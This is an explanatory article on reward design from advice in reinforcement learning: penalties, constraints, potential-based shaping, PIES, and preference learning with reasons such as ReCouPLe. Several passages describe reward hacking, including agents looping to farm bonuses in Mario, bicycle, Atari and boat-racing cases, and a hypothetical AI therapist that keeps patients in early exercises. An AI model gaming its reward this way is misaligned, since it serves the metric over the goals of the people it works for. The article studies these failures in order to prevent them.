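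Such inferences depend on which options the teacher considered. A teacher who says "jump" may never have thought of retreating, in which case the advice puts no limit on the penalty.

A program can also keep a range of possible weights, with a probability for each, instead of a single number. The regression already does this. After one "Losing a life is bad" in the example above, it estimates a weight of −0.5 with a variance of 0.5, which leaves a 24 per cent chance that the true weight is positive. After a second, the chance is 12 per cent. Most of this uncertainty comes from the starting guess, which treats good and bad as equally likely. For losing a life, it would make sense to rule out positive weights once the sign is clear.

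Keeping the range of penalties helps show when to ask the teacher for more information, although it makes no difference to an agent that simply maximises its average reward, because that average depends only on the mean penalty. Suppose the penalty is equally likely to be 2 or 20. Mario should jump on the easy enemy either way, so asking would not help. With the hard enemy, he should jump if the penalty is 2, for a value of 2.8, and retreat if it is 20, for a value of 0. If he can't find out which it is, he should retreat and get 0. Learning the penalty first would raise his average value to 1.4, so asking is worthwhile.

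### A limit instead of a penalty

Some teachers may not want any trade-off. A constraint sets a limit, for example that Mario may die in at most 20 of 100 encounters, and the agent collects as much reward as it can within that limit. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that machine-learning researchers should use constraints when a requirement isn't negotiable. A penalty sets how much reward the agent loses for each violation, but it is hard to predict from that amount how many violations will occur.

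In the level with easy and hard enemies, a penalty below 6.7 leads to 35 deaths per 100 encounters, and a larger one leads to 5 or none. For 20 deaths, Mario would have to jump on every easy enemy and half the hard ones. No penalty makes this the single best choice, though it might happen by chance at exactly 6.7, where the agent has no preference between jumping on a hard enemy and retreating.

One standard way to meet a limit is the Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty during training:

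$$c \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; c + \eta\,(\text{death rate} - \text{limit})\right)$$

The step size η (eta) controls how fast the penalty changes. The penalty rises when Mario dies more often than the limit allows and falls when he dies less often. In this example it would climb to about 6.7 and hover there, as Mario switches between facing the hard enemies and avoiding them. Ramirez and colleagues note that the method can swing back and forth like this or fail to settle, and recommend damping the changes.

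They also tested how hard it is to find the right numbers. In one task, a program sorting items into two classes had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. None of 20 fixed penalties, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of this target, but 15 of 20 step sizes did with the Lagrangian method. The program that met the target with the Lagrangian method sorted 84 per cent of items correctly, compared with 74 per cent for the fixed penalty that satisfied the requirement most closely. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might well have found a suitable penalty. The task also didn't involve reinforcement learning, in which a change in the penalty takes effect only after the agent has relearned how to act.

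A limit is easier to check than a penalty. Anyone can count Mario's deaths and see whether he has stayed within a limit of 20, and raising the limit to 30 is a visible decision, whereas lowering a penalty from 8 to 6 looks like routine tuning. But a limit does nothing to discourage deaths below it. An agent that is allowed 20 deaths will use all 20 if they help it reach more flags, which a teacher who minds each death would not want. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is better for something the teacher wants to discourage rather than rule out. Losing a life in Mario is probably in that category, but spilling hot coffee on a laptop may not be.

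The teacher's wording can't be relied on to set the limit on deaths. Taken literally, "so you do not lose a life" allows none, and Mario can guarantee that only by retreating from every enemy, including the ones his teacher told him to jump on.

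## Rewarding the outcome rather than the recommended action

A teacher who says "Jump on an enemy so you do not lose a life" wants the agent to keep its lives, and jumping is only a means to that. A programmer could ignore the second half of the sentence and give the agent points for jumping on enemies, since the teacher states that action outright. A jump is also easier to detect than a lost life, because the agent's button presses are already available to the program.

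### Jumping forever

Suppose the enemies in the small game come back. Mario jumps on an enemy and removes it. On the next step he can walk to the flag, which earns 10 and ends the game, or wait for a new enemy to appear and jump again. He can repeat this indefinitely, jumping every second step. We ignore deaths for now and use the Mario study's discount factor of 0.95.

Without a bonus, Mario should jump once and take the flag, which is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. With 2 points per jump, this plan is worth 11.5. Jumping forever is worth

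$$2 + 2\gamma^2 + 2\gamma^4 + \dots = \frac{2}{1-\gamma^2} = \frac{2}{0.0975} \approx 20.5$$

so an agent that learns these values never goes to the flag. For a bonus of b, the two plans are equally good when

$$\frac{b}{1-\gamma^2} = b + 10\gamma, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = \frac{10(1-\gamma^2)}{\gamma} \approx 1.03$$

A smaller bonus would be safe here, but the limit depends on how heavily the agent discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit falls to about 0.2. Without discounting, any bonus is too large, because enough small bonuses will always add up to more than 10.

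Jumping forever can still earn the most reward when jumps can kill Mario. If each jump kills him 10 per cent of the time and death ends the game, the limit on the bonus rises to about 1.98. With a bonus of 2, jumping forever earns slightly more, 10.65 against 10.55. The bonus came from advice about staying alive, but this policy kills Mario after ten jumps on average.

A bonus for jumping can do harm even if Mario can collect it only once. Suppose the enemy doesn't come back, Mario survives the jump with probability 0.9, and a safe path around the enemy takes one step longer. Going round is worth about 9.0 and jumping is worth 0.9 × 9.5, or about 8.6, so Mario should go round. A bonus of 2 raises the value of jumping to about 10.6, and he takes a needless risk. A penalty of 5 for losing a life would lower it to about 8.1. With the penalty, the agent can find a safe route that the teacher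 never mentioned.

The form of the outcome reward also matters. A program might turn "do not lose a life" into 1 point for every step Mario stays alive. With a discount factor of 0.95, standing still forever would then be worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, far more than reaching the flag. A penalty for dying doesn't reward waiting, although a very large one can still make Mario hide.

Real agents have found such loops. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They added a reward that seemed reasonable, and the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect it repeatedly.

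Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, reproduced the problem on a 20-by-20 grid. The agent started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right, so they gave it a point for every move right or down. Over 100 attempts the agent got worse at reaching the goal, because it had found a way to keep earning points. Moving right and then back left, for example, earns a point every second step, just as jumping does for Mario.

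### Extra reward that cancels out

Potential-based shaping, the kind of extra reward that LEARN used, avoids these loops. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that it leaves the best policy unchanged, and course notes titled *Reward Shaping* trace the result back to work by Porteus in 1975. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

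$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains reward by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses it again by moving back. To see that nothing is left over, add up the extra rewards for a game that starts in state s₀ and lasts T steps:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. The term for the final state shrinks to zero if the game goes on forever. If the game ends, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which doesn't depend on what the agent does. Its action values therefore become

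$$Q_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Every action in a state loses the same amount, and the best one stays the best.

In the game with returning enemies, let the potential be 2 when the enemy is gone and 0 otherwise, including at the flag.

| Step | Extra reward |
|---|---|
| Mario jumps and removes the enemy | 0.95 × 2 − 0 = 1.9 |
| Mario waits and a new enemy appears | 0.95 × 0 − 2 = −2 |
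| Mario walks to the flag | 0.95 × 0 − 2 = −2 |

A jump followed by a wait now earns 1.9 − 0.95 × 2 = 0, so jumping forever is worth nothing. Jumping once and taking the flag is worth 1.9 + 0.95 × (10 − 2) = 9.5, as it was before shaping. The agent's first jump still earns 1.9, which gives it an early hint even if it has never seen the flag.

Small errors in the formula can bring the problem back. If the programmer leaves out γ, a jump earns Mario 2 and the enemy's return loses him 2 one step later, which discounting reduces to 1.9, so he gains 0.1 each round. This is harmless with a potential of 2, but above about 20.5 he would again jump forever. A final state with a nonzero potential can also mislead the agent. Suppose Mario can end the game by retreating, for a reward of 0, and the designer gives this ending a potential of 12 because it is safe. Retreating at once would earn 0.95 × 12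 = 11.4, more than the 9.5 from the flag.

Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent whose action values start at the potentials makes the same updates as one that starts at zero and receives the shaping reward. In the example, the designer could start every action value for "enemy gone" at 2 instead of adding the shaping reward. These starting values begin to change as soon as the agent learns, unlike the temporary +2000 in the Mario study.

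Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged in every game. A plain bonus for jumping may still be harmless, for example when there is only one enemy and no way round it, but the programmer has to know that about the game.

As with LEARN, shaping can't convey the teacher's value claim, so the penalty for losing a life has to be part of the ordinary reward. Shaping suits the causal claim, which is only meant to help the agent reach its goal sooner.

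For instance, a program could interpret the Mario sentence as meaning that enemies are dangerous, and give states with an enemy ahead a potential of −2 and all other states a potential of 0. Jumping once and taking the flag is then worth 11.5, and jumping forever is worth 2. The gap is still 9.5, so the shaping doesn't change the agent's choice.

### Converting advice about actions

"The enemy is gone" describes a state, and someone had to work out that jumping leads to it. The teacher only recommended an action. *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* extended shaping to such advice by giving potentials to pairs of a state and an action. The extra reward becomes

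$$F(s,a,s',a') = \gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$$

where a′ is the action the agent takes next.

The obvious way to turn "jump on enemies" into a potential punishes jumping, as Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2015) point out in *Shaping Mario with Human Advice*. It gives a potential of 1 to jumping when an enemy is near and 0 to everything else. When Mario jumps, he moves from a state-action pair with potential 1 to one with potential 0, so without discounting he receives 0 − 1 = −1. To make the reward positive, the teacher would also have to give suitable potentials to whatever Mario does after the jump, which requires knowing how the game works.

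The negative reward does no harm if the agent adds Φ(s, a) back to its action values whenever it chooses an action. But the translation can still work badly. In the study with the grid, Harutyunyan and colleagues also had agents balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 10,000 steps. The advice was to push the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. With a discount factor of 0.8, agents that used the advice directly as potentials kept the pole up for about 80 steps at the end of training, compared with 5,115 for agents without advice. With a discount factor of 0.99, the advised agents kept it up for 8,618 steps.

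The remedy in both 2015 papers is to let the agent learn the potentials. Let R_A be the reward that the advice calls for, such as 1 for each approved jump. Alongside its ordinary action values, the agent learns a second set, Φ, using −R_A as the reward. Once these values are accurate, they satisfy on average

$$\Phi(s,a) = -R_A(s,a) + \gamma\Phi(s',a')$$

which rearranges to

$$\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a) = R_A(s,a)$$

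The left side is the shaping reward, so the agent now receives +1 for the jump instead of −1.

To test this in Mario, Harutyunyan and colleagues asked people to watch an agent play its first five episodes and press a key whenever it did something good. There was no key for bad actions. The agent then played another 95 episodes alone. The environment reward already covered coins, defeated enemies, injuries and deaths. In each run, people approved about 45 of the agent's actions, or 1.5 per cent of those they watched. At 25 decisions per second, the teaching lasted about two minutes.

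| | Points during the advised episodes | Points over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | −376 | 470 |
| Advice from non-experts | 401 | 677 |
| Advice from experts | 402 | 774 |

The figures are averages over 21 runs. The experts knew what information the agent had about the game, but their results did not differ significantly from the non-experts'. The early gain is large compared with the standard errors of 50 to 60 points. The non-experts' lead over the whole run is less certain, because it is only about twice its standard error. The teachers gave approval rather than reasons, and treating approval as reward causes other problems.

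Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that their method would leave the best policy unchanged however bad the advice was. Five years later, Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed that this was wrong. The original proof corrected only for the initial potentials, which were all zero, so the agent made no correction. The agent should have added the current potentials back to its action values.

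The game with returning enemies shows why this matters. Suppose the advice is worth 2 per jump and the agent has learned to keep jumping forever. Its learned potentials settle at about −20.5 for jumping and −19.5 for waiting. The shaping reward is then 2 for each jump and 0 for each wait, the same as the plain bonus. When the enemy is gone, waiting has an action value of 19.5 and walking to the flag has 10, so the agent waits. Adding the current potentials to these values lowers waiting to 0 and leaves walking to the flag at 10, so the agent walks to the flag instead.

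Behboudian and colleagues tested both versions on a grid of four squares, with advice that rewarded moving away from the goal. Agents using the 2015 method did not learn the best route, even when they explored more, but agents using the corrected version did. When the advice was good, however, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents with no advice. Their potentials kept falling as the approved actions earned more advice reward. When choosing an action, the agents added the latest and lowest potential, which outweighed the encouragement they had received earlier.

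The Mario scores are still evidence that a little advice can speed up early learning. They don't show whether the advised agents would eventually have played as well as possible, since the experiment stopped after 100 episodes.

Behboudian and colleagues recommend leaving the reward alone. In their method, called PIES, the agent learns its ordinary action values Q from the environment reward and keeps the advice in the separate values Φ. It then chooses the action with the highest

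$$Q(s,a) - \xi\,\Phi(s,a)$$

The minus sign appears because Φ learns from the negative of the advice. The weight ξ (xi) starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, so after C episodes the advice no longer has any influence and the agent relies on what it has learned from the environment reward.

PIES agents found the best route despite bad advice, and good advice helped them learn faster on the grids and in the pole task. However, the researchers chose the best C for each kind of advice. On the four-square grid, this was 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good. With an unfamiliar teacher, nobody would know in advance whether the advice was good, so they couldn't choose C this way.

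This is close to the temporary values in the Mario study, which were probably a better way to use a teacher's instruction than a permanent reward would have been.

### How a small mistake can trap an agent

A program may reward a means without anyone intending it to. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her choice alone doesn't show why she made it. If she likes the taste, her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she chose them only for her health, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

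Marklund and colleagues then describe a simple environment with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small chance ε (epsilon) of reaching the means, which they call the instrumental goal. It can stay there or move on to the end, called the terminal goal, which sends it back to the common state. Suppose ε is 1 per cent and the end is worth M = 100.

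| State | True reward | Mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 5 |
| End | 100 | 100 |

The agent tries to get the highest average reward per step. If it always moves on, a full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state. It truly earns 99 per round, or 99/102 ≈ 0.97 per step. The general formula is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(M-1)}{1+2\varepsilon}$$

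The agent earns 105 per round under the mistaken reward, or about 1.03 per step, but it earns 5 per step by staying at the means, so it stays there. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the lowest average possible in this environment. Any reward above 0.99 at the means has the same effect.

Marklund and colleagues call this kind of mistake conflation of reward and value. A mistaken reward r̂ conflates the two if, for some positive c and some constant k,

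$$c\,\hat{r} + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

Here r is the true reward and V* is the value of each state under the best policy, measured relative to that policy's average reward. The numbers c and k only change the scale and the zero point, which don't affect the agent's choice. The degree of conflation, β (beta), lies between 0 and 1, and a higher β gives the agent more reward for being in a promising state.

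In the example, if we set the value of the common state to 0, the means has a value of about 97 and the end about 99. The means has such a high value because the end is only one step away, so even a small share of that value outweighs the true reward of −1. The mistaken reward of 5 corresponds to a β of about 6 per cent, and about 2 per cent would be enough to trap the agent.

Their main theorem is that the agent ends up with −1 per step for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof requires ε below β/3 and M above 9/β², which is 2,500 when β is 6 per cent. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since the agent in the example gets stuck with M at only 100.

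The theorem applies only to this three-state environment, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit and the agent can often visit other states that have high value but reward well below average. The game with returning enemies is an example. Mario can reach the flag only once, because reaching it ends the game, but he can remove enemies as often as he likes. If the enemies didn't come back, a bonus for jumping could not keep him from the flag forever.

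The same pattern appears in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and others, an agent was trained with a reward function learned from people. To complete the level, the agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. Completing the level ended the game, so the agent could earn no more reward. The learned reward function also gave reward at the top of the ladder, which the agent could reach easily, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. In the game Private Eye, the agent kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him.

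A designer can make the same mistake when writing a reward by hand. In a boat-racing game, designers wanted an agent to finish the course quickly, so they rewarded it for hitting targets along the way. The agent drove in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients practise resisting an urge, such as washing their hands, for a minute at first and then for longer. If the therapist's reward function values these short successes in themselves, and cured patients stop coming back, the therapist may get the most reward by never moving patients past the short exercises. They concede that real reward functions probably won't fit their exact definition of conflation. The loops in the games are better evidence that the problem occurs in practice, although those reward functions may have had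 other faults.

Marklund and colleagues trace much of the problem to how people choose between two short pieces of behaviour. People tend to consider where each is heading as well as what has already happened, but a common learning method is built on the assumption that only what has already happened counts. The researchers prove that if people compare single steps by where they lead, this method learns the value of each state and treats it as reward.

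A stated reason can help here, because "so you do not lose a life" shows that jumping is a means of staying alive. But staying alive may itself be only a means of reaching the flag, so a program can still reward a means instead of the final goal.

### When rewarding the means is worthwhile

An agent may need a very long time to learn from outcomes alone. If Mario has to make ten correct choices in a row to reach the flag, choosing among three actions each time, random play succeeds about once in 59,000 attempts. A reward for each correct choice lets him learn them one at a time. Marklund and colleagues mention that evolution may have done something similar, since people seem to have a built-in desire for food and play, which contribute only indirectly to passing on their genes.

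In the pole task, agents given a plain bonus for pushing the cart in the direction of the lean kept the pole up for 9,511 steps at the end of training, compared with 5,115 for agents without a bonus. A loop did no harm here, because the goal is to keep the pole up for as long as possible. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that the bonus still changed the best policy, since an agent that held the pole perfectly upright would never earn it.

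A permanent bonus for the recommended action is therefore reasonable only if repeating the action is part of the goal, or if the designer knows the game well enough to rule out loops and better alternatives. Giving the bonus only once per enemy doesn't help if new enemies keep appearing. Giving it once per game prevents the loop, but Mario may still jump when he should go round.

In other cases it is safer to let the advice fade, as in PIES, or to use potentials that depend only on the state. State-only potentials can change during learning, for example when a teacher adds a new reason. Behboudian and colleagues cite a proof by Devlin and Kudenko that the best policy stays the same as long as the program uses the potential each state had when the agent visited it. However, Bahrpeyma lists stored experience and reward rescaling among the practices that can affect this guarantee. For instance,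 if a program stores old steps and later recalculates only some of their shaping rewards, the potentials no longer cancel.

Whichever method the designer uses, the agent's total reward is a poor test of whether the method works. In the game with returning enemies, the total rises from 11.5 to 20.5 when Mario stops trying to reach the flag and jumps forever, so a designer who looked only at the total would think Mario had improved. The designer can judge the method better by counting how often Mario reaches the flag and how often he loses a life, and leaving the bonus out of the evaluation.

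## Learning a reward model from reasons attached to comparisons

A teacher can also shape the reward by watching Mario play twice and picking the better run. From many such choices, a program can fit a reward model, a function that predicts how much reward the teacher would assign to any run. Researchers call this preference learning. The teacher can add a reason, such as "The first run is better, because Mario did not lose a life", and several recent methods use such reasons to infer what the teacher based a choice on.

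### What a choice leaves open

Preference learning usually relies on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model assigns totals of r(A) and r(B) to two behaviours, the probability that a person picks A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

The predicted probability that a person chooses A depends only on the difference between the totals. It is 50 per cent if the totals are equal, 73 per cent if A leads by 1, and 88 per cent if A leads by 2. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made more probable. It does this by reducing the loss for each choice, which is minus the logarithm of its predicted probability. A choice with a predicted probability of 88 per cent has a loss of 0.13, while one with 12 per cent has a loss of 2.1.

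A reward model can predict every choice a person makes in the training comparisons and still be wrong about what they want. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box big enough to store toys. In every comparison, the person prefers a run where the arm picks up a large red box to one where it picks up a small blue box. Size and colour predict these choices equally well. If the model learns to use colour, it will give more reward for picking up a small red box than a large blue one.

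More comparisons of the same kind can't show which explanation is right, because they fit both equally well. A choice between a large blue box and a small red one would, but someone has to suspect a problem with colour before showing people that pair. If people give the reason "because it is larger", the new pair isn't needed.

A reward model for Mario could likewise confuse jumping on enemies with surviving if Mario does both in most of the preferred runs.

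### Asking which feature mattered

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two ways of driving in a simulator and asked which they preferred. They then asked which feature was most responsible for the preference. Their reward was a weighted sum of seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and distance from the centre of the lane. The program assumed that people usually name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward:

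$$P(f) = \frac{e^{\beta |w_f d_f|}}{\sum_i e^{\beta |w_i d_i|}}$$

Here w_f is the weight of feature f, d_f is the difference between the two drives on that feature, and β measures how reliably people name the right feature. Basu and colleagues' main version of the formula takes the absolute value of the difference but not of the weight. Under that version, people would be unlikely to name a feature with a negative weight, such as lives lost. The version above, which they used to estimate β, avoids this problem.

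Suppose Mario keeps his life and collects three coins in one run, then loses a life and collects one coin in another. The teacher prefers the first run. The reward weights could be −3 per life lost and 0.5 per coin, or −1 per life lost and 1.5 per coin. Both sets put the first run ahead by 4, so the preference alone can't distinguish between them. But if β is 1, the teacher would give lives as the reason with a probability of 88 per cent under the first set and 12 per cent under the second. If the two sets were equally likely beforehand, the answer "lives" raises the probability of the first to 88 per cent.

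In simulations with 20 different sets of true weights, the program learned faster when it also asked about features, even when the simulated people made mistakes. Basu and colleagues then recruited ten students, who answered 20 questions of each type. In ten new traffic situations, the students preferred the driving learned with feature questions 74 per cent of the time.

In a small pilot study, people's choices were also more consistent when they had to name a feature. The questions may have made people look more carefully, but the program had selected pairs that differed in only a few features, which are easier to compare. Allowing "I don't know" as an answer helped in a simulation, presumably because it removed some of the least reliable answers.

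Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, asked people to compare two mushrooms as a whole and then feature by feature, for example by saying which mushroom's colour they preferred. The reward model learned from both kinds of answer, weighted equally. People could also describe which features had mattered, and the program treated any feature they left out as irrelevant to that choice.

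This assumption lets the program create new comparisons. If someone prefers a large red box to a small blue one "because it is larger", the program swaps the colours and records the missing comparison, that the person would also prefer a large blue box to a small red one. When two mushrooms differ in six features and the person mentions one, the program can swap the other five in 31 combinations, each of which produces an additional comparison.

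With simulated answers, the combined method needed fewer comparisons than choices alone to learn an accurate reward, and its advantage was greatest when few features mattered. It also did better than choices alone in a flight-booking task where real people wrote the descriptions. GPT-4 converted these descriptions, some of which were untidy, into lists of relevant features.

Peng and colleagues then tested the mushroom task with 36 people, 12 for each type of question. The results were similar, although the participants worked from preferences the researchers had assigned. People who had to compare every feature took longer and were more frustrated than people who only made choices. People who made choices and also described what mattered showed no significant increase in either. That is promising for collecting reasons, but with only 12 people per group, the study could have missed a real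 difference.

This assumption is risky in Mario, as is the similar one Sumers and colleagues made about things a teacher leaves out. Suppose Mario survives and reaches the flag in one run, and dies before the flag in the other. The teacher prefers the first "because he did not lose a life". If the program swaps which run reached the flag, it will record that the teacher prefers surviving without the flag to reaching it and losing a life. The teacher may disagree, and may have left out the flag only because it seemed obvious. Peng and colleagues limit such errors by swapping only the values that appear in the pair, without assuming that an unmentioned feature never matters.

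### Turning the reason into a direction

Both of these methods need a list of features that people can understand. Hwang and colleagues' method, ReCouPLe, works with ordinary sentences. It uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts with similar meanings tend to have similar lists. A language model called T5 produces an embedding θ for the task description, such as "pick up the larger cube", and another, ψ, for the reason. T5 doesn't change during training. A separate neural network learns to convert each behaviour into a list of the same length, φ. The reward multiplies the behaviour's numbers by the matching numbers for the task and adds up the results:

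$$r = \phi \cdot \theta$$

A list of numbers can also be drawn as an arrow, so the reason has a direction. ReCouPLe splits the behaviour's arrow into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\psi \cdot \psi}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

The reward splits in the same way, into r∥, the part that the reason explains, and r⊥, everything else. Training then combines three losses.

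The reason loss applies the Bradley-Terry formula to r∥ alone, so the reward model has to predict the person's choice from the part of the reward that matches the reason.

The consistency loss stops the rest of the reward from explaining the choice. In the equality variant, ReCouPLe-EC, it penalises any difference in r⊥ between the two behaviours:

$$L_{\text{eq}} = \big(r_\perp(A) - r_\perp(B)\big)^2$$

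The inequality variant, ReCouPLe-IC, allows such a difference but encourages the preferred behaviour's lead to be larger in r∥ than in r⊥. It also includes the ordinary preference loss on the whole reward. Hwang and colleagues recommend the equality variant when a few reasons explain most choices and the behaviours are otherwise alike, and the inequality variant when behaviours differ in many ways.

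The ratio loss applies when r∥ makes up more than a set share, α, of the reward's total size. Without this loss, the model might base the entire reward on the reason and lose other information about the task.

### One pair by hand

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. The first represents a box's size and the second its colour, with positive values for red. The large red box, A, has the embedding (2, 1), and the small blue box, B, has (1, −1). The reason "because it is larger" points along (1, 0), and the task vector is (0.8, 0.6).

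| | Large red box | Small blue box | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward along the reason | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Remaining reward | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | −1 × 0.6 = −0.6 | 1.2 |
| Total | 2.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The total reward gives the person's choice a predicted probability of 0.88, so ordinary preference learning would correct little. But most of the reward difference comes from colour, and the part along the reason gives a probability of only 0.69. The equality penalty is 1.2² = 1.44, by far the largest loss in this example.

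Swapping the colours shows why the penalty is useful. A large blue box has the embedding (2, −1) and a reward of 1.0, while a small red box has (1, 1) and a reward of 1.4, so the model wrongly ranks the small box higher. If training reduces the colour values to a tenth, the rewards become 1.54 for the large blue box and 0.86 for the small red one.

The inequality variant compares the two differences directly. If the difference is 0.8 along the reason and 1.2 elsewhere, its formula gives a score of 0.40, where 0.5 would mean the two were equal. Training would therefore push the difference along the reason to become the larger one. Once it is much larger, this variant has little effect on the difference elsewhere, even if some reward for colour remains.

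Reversing the reason's arrow leaves both parts of the reward unchanged. The program therefore learns what mattered from the reason and whether it was good or bad from the choice. This helps when a teacher says "because he did not lose a life", since the program doesn't have to work out the sign from the word "not".

The formula also depends on how much the reason has in common with the task description. If their embeddings were at right angles, the reward along the reason would be zero whatever the network learned. In Hwang and colleagues' cube tasks, the two texts overlap strongly because both contain the word "larger". A description such as "reach the flag" and a reason about losing lives would probably overlap less.

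### How well ReCouPLe worked

Hwang and colleagues tested the method in simulation with two cubes that differed in size and colour. A robot had to pick, place, push or pull the larger one. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking and pulling tasks and blue in the placing and pushing tasks. Each task had 1,000 comparisons, all with the reason "the cube is larger". The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model gave the preferred behaviour the higher reward.

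| Colours swapped | Picking, two tasks | Placing, two tasks | Picking, four tasks | Pulling, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, no reasons | 0.540 | 0.830 | 0.540 | 0.867 |
| Shared model, no reasons | 0.600 | 0.820 | 0.707 | 0.907 |
| Simpler method with reasons | 0.620 | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.913 |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 0.820 | 0.940 | 0.773 | 0.860 |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 0.633 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.867 |

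For picking in the two-task setting, accuracy rose from 0.54 without reasons to 0.82 with them. Part of that gain comes from training on two tasks at once, so the fairer baseline is 0.60, the accuracy after training on both tasks without reasons. With four tasks the gain was smaller, and for pulling, ReCouPLe-EC did worse than the models without reasons.

The simpler method, which Hwang and colleagues adapted from the work of Peng and colleagues, trains a separate score for how well a behaviour matches the reason but puts no limit on the rest of the reward. It did best at pulling, but in most of the other tests it was little better than ignoring the reasons.

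ReCouPLe seems to be effective because it restricts the rest of the reward. Without the consistency loss, average accuracy with swapped colours fell from 0.87 to 0.73 in the two-task setting, close to that of a shared model without reasons. Removing the ratio loss as well made almost no further difference.

The gains were larger when the reward model learned from camera images. For picking in the two-task setting, the models trained without reasons scored 0.167, far below chance, so they had evidently learned to judge by colour, while ReCouPLe-EC scored 0.707. With four tasks, ReCouPLe-EC scored at least 0.96 on each task, including pulling.

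A teacher may not want to explain every choice, and ReCouPLe doesn't seem to need them to. ReCouPLe-EC scored 0.783 for picking with reasons on a quarter of the pairs, compared with 0.820 with reasons on every pair. Its score rose to 0.867 when the reasons were given in 16 different wordings, such as "object is larger" and "smaller cube is not picked".

Increasing the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 pairs per task also raised ReCouPLe-EC's score for picking from 0.733 to 0.913. Hwang and colleagues say the other methods soon stopped improving, but their figures support this only for placing. For picking, the simpler method with reasons improved more than ReCouPLe-EC, from 0.540 to 0.760, though it still scored much lower.

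A second set of experiments tested whether the benefit of reasons carries over to a new task. The reward model was trained on three robot tasks: pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall, and lifting it over a wall. The test task was lifting the puck with no wall in the way. The shared model without reasons scored 0.547, barely better than guessing, and ReCouPLe-EC scored 0.663. The improvement is encouraging but not conclusive, because there were only 100 test pairs. On one of the training tasks, pushing past the wall, reasons reduced the score from 0.893 to 0.843.

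No person wrote the reasons in these experiments. In the cube tasks, the reason was always true. For the puck, a program chose the reason at random, favouring aspects on which the preferred behaviour had the biggest advantage. If that behaviour was ahead by 2 on grip and 1 on distance but behind by 1 on speed, the program would name grip about 71 per cent of the time, distance 26 per cent and speed 4 per cent. The program could therefore sometimes name the wrong aspect, but the researchers didn't measure the effect. Their results don't show how ReCouPLe would handle a teacher who is mistaken or insincere.

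### Reason labels for an off-road robot

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), the reasons came from people, but in a simpler form. People watched pairs of runs in which a simulated off-road robot drove to a goal around obstacles, picked the better run, and ticked one or more reasons from a fixed list, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". The data contained 350 comparisons, but the researchers don't report how many people made them or who they were.

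Their neural network has two outputs, the reward for each step and a prediction of the reasons people ticked. Both use the same internal features. This resembles how Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to predict explanations, and it may help the network learn features that matter to people. But the reward doesn't have to depend on the reasons. The network could predict "safe clearance" correctly and still compute the reward from other features.

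Comparisons of whole runs don't determine the reward at each step, so Nayak and colleagues also added a regularisation loss, which penalises large rewards and abrupt changes in reward from one step to the next. The robot then learned from the environment reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the learned reward. Three annotators compared runs without knowing which version of the robot had produced them.

| Reward model trained on | Success, weight 0.1 | Annotators' preference, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Annotators' preference, weight 0.2 |
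|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
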